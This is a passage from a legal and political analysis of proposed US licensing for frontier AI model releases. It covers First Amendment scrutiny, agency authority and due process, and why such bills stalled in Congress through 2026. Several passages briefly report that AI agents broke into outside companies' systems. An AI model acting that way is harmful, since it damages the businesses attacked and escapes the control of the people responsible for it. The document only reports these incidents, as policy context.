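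Blocking a model also blocks what people would read and write with it, so the dispute over whether weights are speech matters less than it seems. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban a video game on the ground that its machine code, by itself, isn't speech. Mark expects courts to treat a chatbot's text as the amplified speech of its user. Whether a model's output counts as speech is still an open question. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, reports that the first court to face it was "not prepared" to call the output speech, and that the case then settled.

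A license that restricts only open-weight release should be easier to defend in court. Users could still use the model through the company's servers and would lose access only to the weights, which have the weaker claim to protection. The tiers in the 2024 Romney framework could have allowed such a license.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any license for them regardless. This is sensible, because the whole law's survival would otherwise depend on how courts answer that question.

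### Which standard a court would apply

| Standard | When a court would use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The license depends on what a model says | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The license targets what a model does and affects speech incidentally | An important interest and a rule reasonably suited to it |
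| Rational basis | Releasing a model isn't speech | A legitimate aim and a plausible connection to it |

The level of scrutiny a court applies would depend largely on how officials test models. A court might apply strict scrutiny if officials read a model's answers about pathogens, because they would be judging content. Testing whether a model breaks into a server is closer to judging conduct. Mark expects a licensing law to involve both kinds of test.

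The government can win even under strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let it forbid a group from teaching terrorist organizations to resolve conflicts peacefully, without proof of an imminent attack. Mark thinks help with bioweapons would fit this precedent but loss of control might seem too speculative. The objection about loss of control has weakened since 2025, now that AI agents have broken into real companies' systems. In January 2025 the Court also upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it shut down in the United States. It assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and found that the risk of China obtaining users' data was enough to justify the law.

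A license confined to weapons and hacking would probably survive a challenge to its aims. Its procedures would be easier to attack.

The lower tiers could also be challenged under the First Amendment, because a duty to publish information compels a company to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient test that courts have often used for factual disclosures, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The case is on appeal. An appeals court had already blocked a California law requiring online services to assess risks to children, partly because it forced them to give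 opinions. The FRONTIER Act's public safety frameworks are open to a similar objection. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, but this is difficult when the subject is catastrophic risk.

Judges may be more willing to allow restrictions on AI when the harm is concrete. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude images of people, finding that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. An appeals court is reviewing the law. Kosseff (2026) expects in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that the appeal may settle what an AI company must know or intend to be liable.

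### The Cato Institute's objection

Will Duffield, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model law an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz answered that critics from Cato and Reason say such things about every bill. He wanted to know which bills would really fail in court, and how likely that was. His complaint about the critics is fair, but it does not address whether the model law is an unconstitutional prior restraint.

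Mark's analysis offers a better reply. Duffield is right that a release permit may be a prior restraint, but that alone does not make it unconstitutional. But the model law would do badly on some of the Supreme Court's conditions. Its standards are vague, because officials would write the scoring rules and could count an applicant's reputation. Developers would have to earn a passing score, whereas the Court puts the burden on the government. The draft allows appeals. Its 60-day deadline looks prompt for a federal agency, but in 1968 the Court found 50 to 57 days too long for Chicago's film censors. Judges would probably allow more time for testing a frontier model than for watching a film, but they would be less patient with an agency that missed its deadline for lack of staff.

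If a court found a provision unconstitutional, the draft would direct the court to amend it, preserving as much protection against major security risks as the Constitution allowed. Another critic, Matt Mittelsteadt, read this as a claim that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz defended the clause as a way to carry out Congress's intent, but he was unsure of the law. Federal courts generally refuse to rewrite statutes, so the clause might have little effect.

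Cato's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (Inserra, 2024) also argues, more broadly, that rules like the Blumenthal-Hawley framework would keep out new companies and so leave the public with fewer models that reflect different views. Inserra sees possible constitutional problems mainly in rules that explicitly favor a viewpoint. None of the federal licensing proposals would judge a model by its opinions, but an official with enough discretion could do so without admitting it, and narrow criteria are the best protection against that.

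### What Congress can leave to an agency

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. Mark is certain that AI licensing is a major question and finds no existing statute that would support it. The Commerce Department's standards institute can write standards but cannot enforce them. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to require reports on large models, exists to secure supplies, not to keep products off the market. The sponsors of S. 5616 evidently worried about this gap, since the bill includes a finding that the government "may lack authorities" to respond to extreme risks from frontier models.

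The government's use of export law against Anthropic in June 2026 raises a similar doubt. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export rules exempt widely disseminated software, and this exemption reflects First Amendment values and gave Anthropic a plausible defense.

A statute that expressly lets officials refuse a release would remove most of the risk that a court finds Congress never meant to grant that power. The Center for AI Policy's draft also includes a section on the major questions doctrine. That section authorizes the agency to make policy judgments and directs courts to read the law broadly. This would help the government answer such a challenge but hurt it in a First Amendment case, where officials' broad discretion is itself grounds for objection.

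Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading, which makes loose technical definitions risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether training compute includes the operations used to generate synthetic training data, or those repeated after a failed run. A company might be above 10^26 operations by one count and below it by another. If Congress left the question open, a judge could settle it. Congress can avoid this by expressly authorizing the agency to define the term. A court would then mainly check that the agency stayed within its authority and gave good reasons.

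Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but this requirement is easy to meet. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets the Federal Communications Commission decide how much to collect for telephone and internet subsidies. Even the undefined top tier in the Center for AI Policy's draft would probably pass, because the draft lists what the agency should consider when defining it.

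Writing the first threshold into the statute would also make it easier to defend in court. An agency must support its numbers with evidence, or a court can strike them down as arbitrary, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research shows models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Congress usually needs only a plausible reason for drawing a line. It could set the initial threshold and let the agency raise or lower it for stated reasons.

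Changing the licensing threshold could take eight months, because White House review of an important rule can last 90 days, public comment another 60 and a second White House review 90 more. In about that time, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability. Mark therefore wants Congress to exempt AI licensing from these steps. He points to aviation, where the government issued rules in 2003, without the usual public comment, for revoking the certificates of pilots who posed security risks. A federal appeals court accepted the omission. But a complete exemption would be unwise, because public comment helps an agency produce the clear standards and evidence that judges look for later. Congress could let urgent changes take effect at once and require comment afterwards.

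### What a refused developer is owed

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without due process, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Courts weigh the company's interest, the chance of a mistake and the burden of further procedures on the government.

To have a right to a hearing, a developer must first have a legal claim to the license. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a professor with a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when his university did not renew it, because he had only hoped for another year. A developer applying for its first license could be in the same position if officials had wide discretion. If the statute promised a license to anyone who met its criteria, the developer would have a much stronger claim. Clear criteria therefore make individual refusals easier to challenge, although they also make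 the law as a whole easier to defend.

In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first considering whether he might be at fault. Mark concludes that an AI developer would normally be entitled to a hearing before the government revoked its license. Officials could act first in an emergency, as courts have allowed with diseased food, but they would need evidence of the danger. He also suggests that licenses should expire unless renewed, so that no company gains a permanent entitlement. But if licenses expired too quickly, few customers would build a business on the model.

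The informal controls of 2026 offered developers much less. A company would struggle to show that officials misapplied criteria it had never seen. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's June directive, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the White House's unpublished review framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

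Mark considers a claim of unequal treatment unlikely to succeed unless officials single out a company without a rational basis. In 2000 the Supreme Court allowed such a claim by a homeowner whose village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land but only 15 feet from her neighbors. A developer might also demand compensation for its investment in a model it could not release, a question Mark leaves aside.

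### Which proposals would be easiest to defend

| Proposal | Grounds for stopping a release | Time limit | Who must make the case | Access to a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy draft, 2024 | A low score on broad criteria | 60 days, if staff are available | The developer | After an appeal board |
| S. 5616, 2024 | Weapons and hacking risks | 90 days once the office accepts the notice | Mostly the government | Not mentioned |
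| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days for a provisional order | The government | After a final order, or earlier for constitutional claims |
| ARI blueprint, 2026 | Present or imminent severe harm | 72 hours, unless the government goes to court | The government | Automatic if the order continues |

The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint have the best procedures, but they are not licenses. S. 5616 comes closest to a defensible license because its grounds are narrow and the statute itself sets the threshold. Congress could easily add an express right to sue and a deadline for accepting a developer's notice.

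The bill's lack of a waiting period is a harder problem. Congress could require a short wait after the developer submits its test results. If officials wanted to block the model for longer, they would have to persuade a judge before the wait ended. That would meet the Court's demand for a prompt decision and still give the government a chance to act before anyone downloaded the weights.

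## Why no licensing bill has become law

Congress has never voted, in committee or on the floor, on whether to require a license to release an AI model. Hardly any bills would have required one, and most proposals described as licensing were outlines, briefs or model laws that no member introduced.

### The record

| Proposal | Ever a bill? | Sponsors and committee | Last recorded action | Status in early December 2026 |
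|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | No | None | Published September 2023 | Gave way to S. 2938 |
| Romney framework | No | None | Letter of April 2024 | Gave way to S. 5616 |
| Center for AI Policy model laws | No | No member appears to have introduced either version | Revised April 2025 | Inactive |
| S. 5616 | Yes | Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan; Senate Commerce | Referred December 19, 2024 | Expired January 3, 2025 |
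| S. 2938 | Yes | Hawley, Blumenthal, later Blackburn; Senate Commerce | Referred September 29, 2025; Blackburn joined in March 2026 | Pending |
| ControlAI's licenses | No | None | Published as a brief | Not introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Yes | Obernolte, Trahan and others; House Energy and Commerce, House Science | Referred July 23, 2026 | Pending |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 | Yes | Sanders in the Senate, Casar in the House | Introduced September 23, 2026 | Pending |
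| OpenAI, Anthropic and ARI plans | No | None | Published 2026 | Not introduced |

Only two of the four federal bills, S. 5616 and the Sanders-Casar bill, would let officials refuse a release as part of a regular review. The FRONTIER Act would allow refusal only by emergency order. S. 5616 was pending for 15 days, and the Sanders-Casar bill had been pending for 73 days by December 5, 2026. By then, nearly 1,300 days had passed since Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and a bill to create anything like one had been pending on about 88 of them.

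Sanders has also proposed an indirect route to licensing. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes a bill he introduced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt construction of AI data centers until Congress passes other laws, including one requiring the government to review and approve AI products before release. The bill would give companies that need data centers a reason to accept a license, though it would not create one itself.

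All the pending bills will expire on January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends. Their sponsors now have about as little time left to pass them as Romney had to pass his bill in December 2024.

### Bills without a license failed too

Very few bills of any kind become law. The Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024 enacted 274 of more than 16,000 bills and joint resolutions, or about one in sixty. If two licensing bills had average odds, there would be about a 97 percent chance that neither passed. The absence of a licensing law is therefore weak evidence that Congress objects to licensing in particular. Some bills start with far better odds than others, however, so a more useful comparison is with AI bills that had powerful sponsors and required no license.

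John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3312 in November 2023. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) lists four Republicans and four Democrats as sponsors. As introduced, the bill had two risk classes based on how people use a system. "High-impact" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, would need transparency reports. "Critical-impact" systems, such as those that run power grids, would also need a risk assessment, and their developers would certify their own compliance with federal standards. The bill was tiered but did not require a license, because developers would not need an official's approval.

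The second case is S. 4178, from Maria Cantwell and Todd Young. In April 2024 IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relayed a Politico report that the two senators planned a "licensing regime" for deploying advanced models. The bill they introduced on April 18 covered standards, evaluation tools and research, and did not require anyone to get a license. The senators may have dropped the idea, or the early report may have been wrong. Interest in licensing on Capitol Hill peaked that month, with the Romney framework and the Center for AI Policy's model law both coming out within days of the Politico report.

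The Senate Commerce Committee approved both bills on July 31, 2024, according to Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* and its page on S. 4178. The committee did not formally report them to the full Senate until December 18, one day before Romney introduced S. 5616. Neither got a floor vote.

S. 4178 had very powerful sponsors. Cantwell chaired the committee, and FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* lists Chuck Schumer, who controlled the Senate's schedule as majority leader, among the cosponsors.

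H.R. 9497, a House bill from the same year that also had industry support, would have written a federal AI testing center into law. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the bill's supporters, along with the Center for AI Policy. The committee approved the bill on September 11, 2024, but it went no further. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that nearly two years later the same committee approved another bill to put the testing center into law.

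| Bill | What a developer would have to do | Advantages | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3312 | Report, assess risks, certify its own compliance | Sponsors split evenly between the parties | Out of committee |
| S. 4178 | Nothing compulsory before release | The committee chair and the majority leader | Out of committee |
| H.R. 9497 | Nothing compulsory before release | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and safety advocates | Out of committee |
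| S. 2938 | Submit to testing | Sponsors from both parties | Referred to committee |
| S. 5616 | Submit test results and risk a prohibition | Sponsors from both parties | Referred to committee |

The license is probably not the main obstacle, since none of the milder bills has passed. It may still be an additional obstacle, because the three bills that got out of committee required the least of frontier developers. But S. 2938 has no license either, and it had gone more than 14 months without a committee vote.

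As of August 2026, the only enacted law in Steptoe's selective list is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them. The law addressed a harm that had already happened to identifiable victims and that almost nobody wanted to defend. A licensing bill meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not occurred lacks these advantages.

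### Timing and the change of government

Timing alone explains why S. 5616 failed in 2024, since no committee could have considered such a bill in two weeks over Christmas. Four of its five sponsors were still in the Senate in January 2025 and could have reintroduced the same text on the first day, but none appears to have done so, and timing doesn't explain why. S. 3312 had thirteen months and also failed, so an earlier start might not have saved S. 5616.

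The change of administration better explains the silence on licensing after January 2025. On his first day in office, President Trump repealed Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had required developers to report large models. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. In May, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. Within a year of the Romney framework, Congress was mainly debating whether anyone should regulate AI at all.

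In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, which suggests that few senators were willing to leave AI without rules. But letting states regulate AI is much easier than agreeing on a federal regulator.

Licensing had stalled before the change of government. Democrats held the White House and the Senate in 2023 and 2024, and Schumer took a personal interest in the subject. In May 2024 the working group that Romney and his colleagues had written to published its roadmap for AI policy. It called for at least $32 billion a year in federal research funding. On licensing, it only asked committees to work out when testing before release should be compulsory. The group had thus set the idea aside eight months before Trump took office. Any bill would also have needed Republican support, because Republicans controlled the House throughout.

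### Opposition and its money

Companies, open-source advocates and libertarians all opposed licensing, for different reasons. IBM preferred liability, developers of open models saw that licensing could stop them from releasing models openly, and Cato and Reason objected to the government's power over speech and business.

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent about $260,000 on lobbying in 2023, the year Altman asked for a license, and about $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. Meta, then the leading American publisher of open-weight models, spent more than $24 million in 2024 on all issues. The disclosures list total spending and the bills or topics lobbied on, but not what lobbyists said in meetings, so nobody can calculate how much of the money went toward opposing licensing.

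Campaign money has since become much larger than these sums. Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, supports candidates who want light national rules in place of state ones. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. A member of Congress thinking of sponsoring a licensing bill now has to consider the risk of an expensive opposing campaign at the next election, which was not a serious worry in 2023.

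It is harder to show that this opposition defeated any particular bill. S. 5616 expired before a lobbying campaign could have mattered. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (March 2026) noted that Blackburn's support might help the bill in committee, where she chairs a subcommittee, but that industry opposition might stop it. The bill did stall, perhaps because of that opposition or perhaps because the committee had other priorities. Industry opposition does not easily explain the failure of H.R. 9497, which the largest companies supported. Opposition probably influenced which bills senators wrote more than which ones they passed. For example, Blumenthal and Hawley called for licensing in 2023 but left it out of their bill two years later.

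### Few people worked for a license

The Center for AI Policy was the only group in Washington that had written a full licensing bill and made passing it a central aim, but it could not find a member of Congress to introduce it. In May 2025 Green-Lowe wrote that the group's usual donors had declined to keep funding it and that it would have to close within 30 days unless others funded it. It later ended most of its work.

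He blamed the donors in part for generally preferring research to advocacy. He had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the outcome partly supports it. By 2025 researchers had written many papers on thresholds, audits and licenses, including several that shaped these bills, but hardly anyone had the job of finding a sponsor for a licensing bill. ARI, which is still active, asks for government examiners and emergency orders rather than licensing.

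The 2023 campaign for licensing relied heavily on support from AI companies. When Altman and Smith lost interest, no union, professional body or large membership organization was ready to take over. In 2024, AI licensing had no constituency comparable to the one for drug licensing in the 1930s. Congress first required proof of safety for new drugs in 1938, after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children, and the victims' families wrote to the government demanding action.

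Better advocacy would probably have produced a bill earlier, but it is less likely to have produced a law. S. 4178 had the support of the people who set the Senate's agenda and still did not become law.

### The dispute over preemption

Preemption has been the main obstacle to broad AI bills since 2025. It was a minor issue in Congress before then, so it cannot explain why bills failed in 2024.

Senate rules make passage difficult because ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. Republicans held 53 seats in the Congress elected in 2024, so a bill needed at least seven votes from the Democratic caucus. Many Republicans, and most of the industry, want a federal law chiefly because it would replace state laws. According to Roll Call, Cantwell opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. Other Democrats dislike the FRONTIER Act's preemption of state laws.

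A license could in theory settle the dispute, because states that trusted a strong federal regulator would have less need for their own rules. But a stronger regulator would lose Republican votes, while a weaker one would lose the support of Democrats and safety groups. In June, for example, a safety group complained that Obernolte and Trahan's draft did too little against the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their stronger July bill won over some critics, but no committee had voted on it by early September.

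### What the states did instead

California came closest to a strict law. In August 2024 its legislature passed Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have assessed that risk themselves, and the state attorney general could have sued those that judged it badly. Even this bill would not have created a licensing system, because developers would not have needed approval to release a model.

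OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Eight California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill and wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking him to veto it. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it sorted models by size and cost, so it might miss small but dangerous models while burdening harmless uses of large ones.

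Exactly a year after vetoing Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents but doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban before she signed the bill that December. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, also requires yearly independent audits starting in 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

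These three laws probably made a federal license less likely, because they gave Congress a tested and much less controversial model to copy, as Obernolte and Trahan did in their June draft. Legislators can also now say that frontier AI is already regulated. Companies that comply with all three laws have a reason to want a single federal version of the same duties, but not an additional license requirement.

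States turned to disclosure laws because stricter rules had already failed. California's Democratic governor, whose state is home to most of the leading developers, would not accept even a ban that developers enforced on themselves. Disclosure laws are therefore at least as much a result of weak support for licensing as a cause of it. They may also help a future licensing proposal, since they will give regulators their first steady supply of incident reports to use as evidence.

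### What changed in 2026

The summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, changed how members of Congress talk about AI. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found a broader willingness to regulate but no quick way to do it. According to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, an Anthropic researcher's resignation did much to move Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Thune to negotiate a safety bill. As majority leader, Thune now has the power that Schumer had in 2024, but he told reporters in September that he did not know whether the bill would get "any traction".

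In 2023, a question from Senator John Kennedy prompted Altman's call for a licensing agency. By September 2026, Kennedy was proposing a "kill switch" that the companies would control themselves. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that he planned to seek the Senate's unanimous consent for it because he thought any larger AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably afterwards too. The only AI measure that Congress might plausibly have finished before the elections dealt with the electricity costs of data centers, and *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) called it relatively toothless.

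Polls suggest that a majority of Americans favored caution on AI before any of these bills existed, and that this was not enough to pass one. In July 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, found that 72 percent of voters preferred to slow AI down. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities in both parties, said that AI was developing too fast. The questions differ, so the two figures do not show a decline. Voters can want slower development without knowing or caring whether it comes through a license, an audit or a lawsuit, and legislators have little to fear from disappointing them until AI becomes an issue that decides how people vote.

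The administration's behavior is stronger evidence of a shift. In January 2025 it repealed rules that only required reporting, but by June 2026 it was requiring Anthropic to obtain a license for foreign access. It is no longer plausible that Republican officials reject on principle any government power to hold back a model.

President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson may still reject a statute. In September Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, according to Roll Call. Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. The administration can already stop a release by letter, so it has little to gain from a law that would add published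 criteria, deadlines and judicial review. Its informal controls substitute for a license, much as the state laws do, and let Congress put off the question.

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees an appetite for heavy regulation among members of the Congress that meets in January 2027. He notes that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto, and he hopes this will lead to light regulation instead. A veto would be hard to override, because that takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, and no AI licensing bill has ever had more than five Senate sponsors. Until January 2029, a licensing bill would need either that majority or Trump's signature, and he is more likely to sign one that leaves him the powers he used in June than one that gives them to an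 independent regulator.
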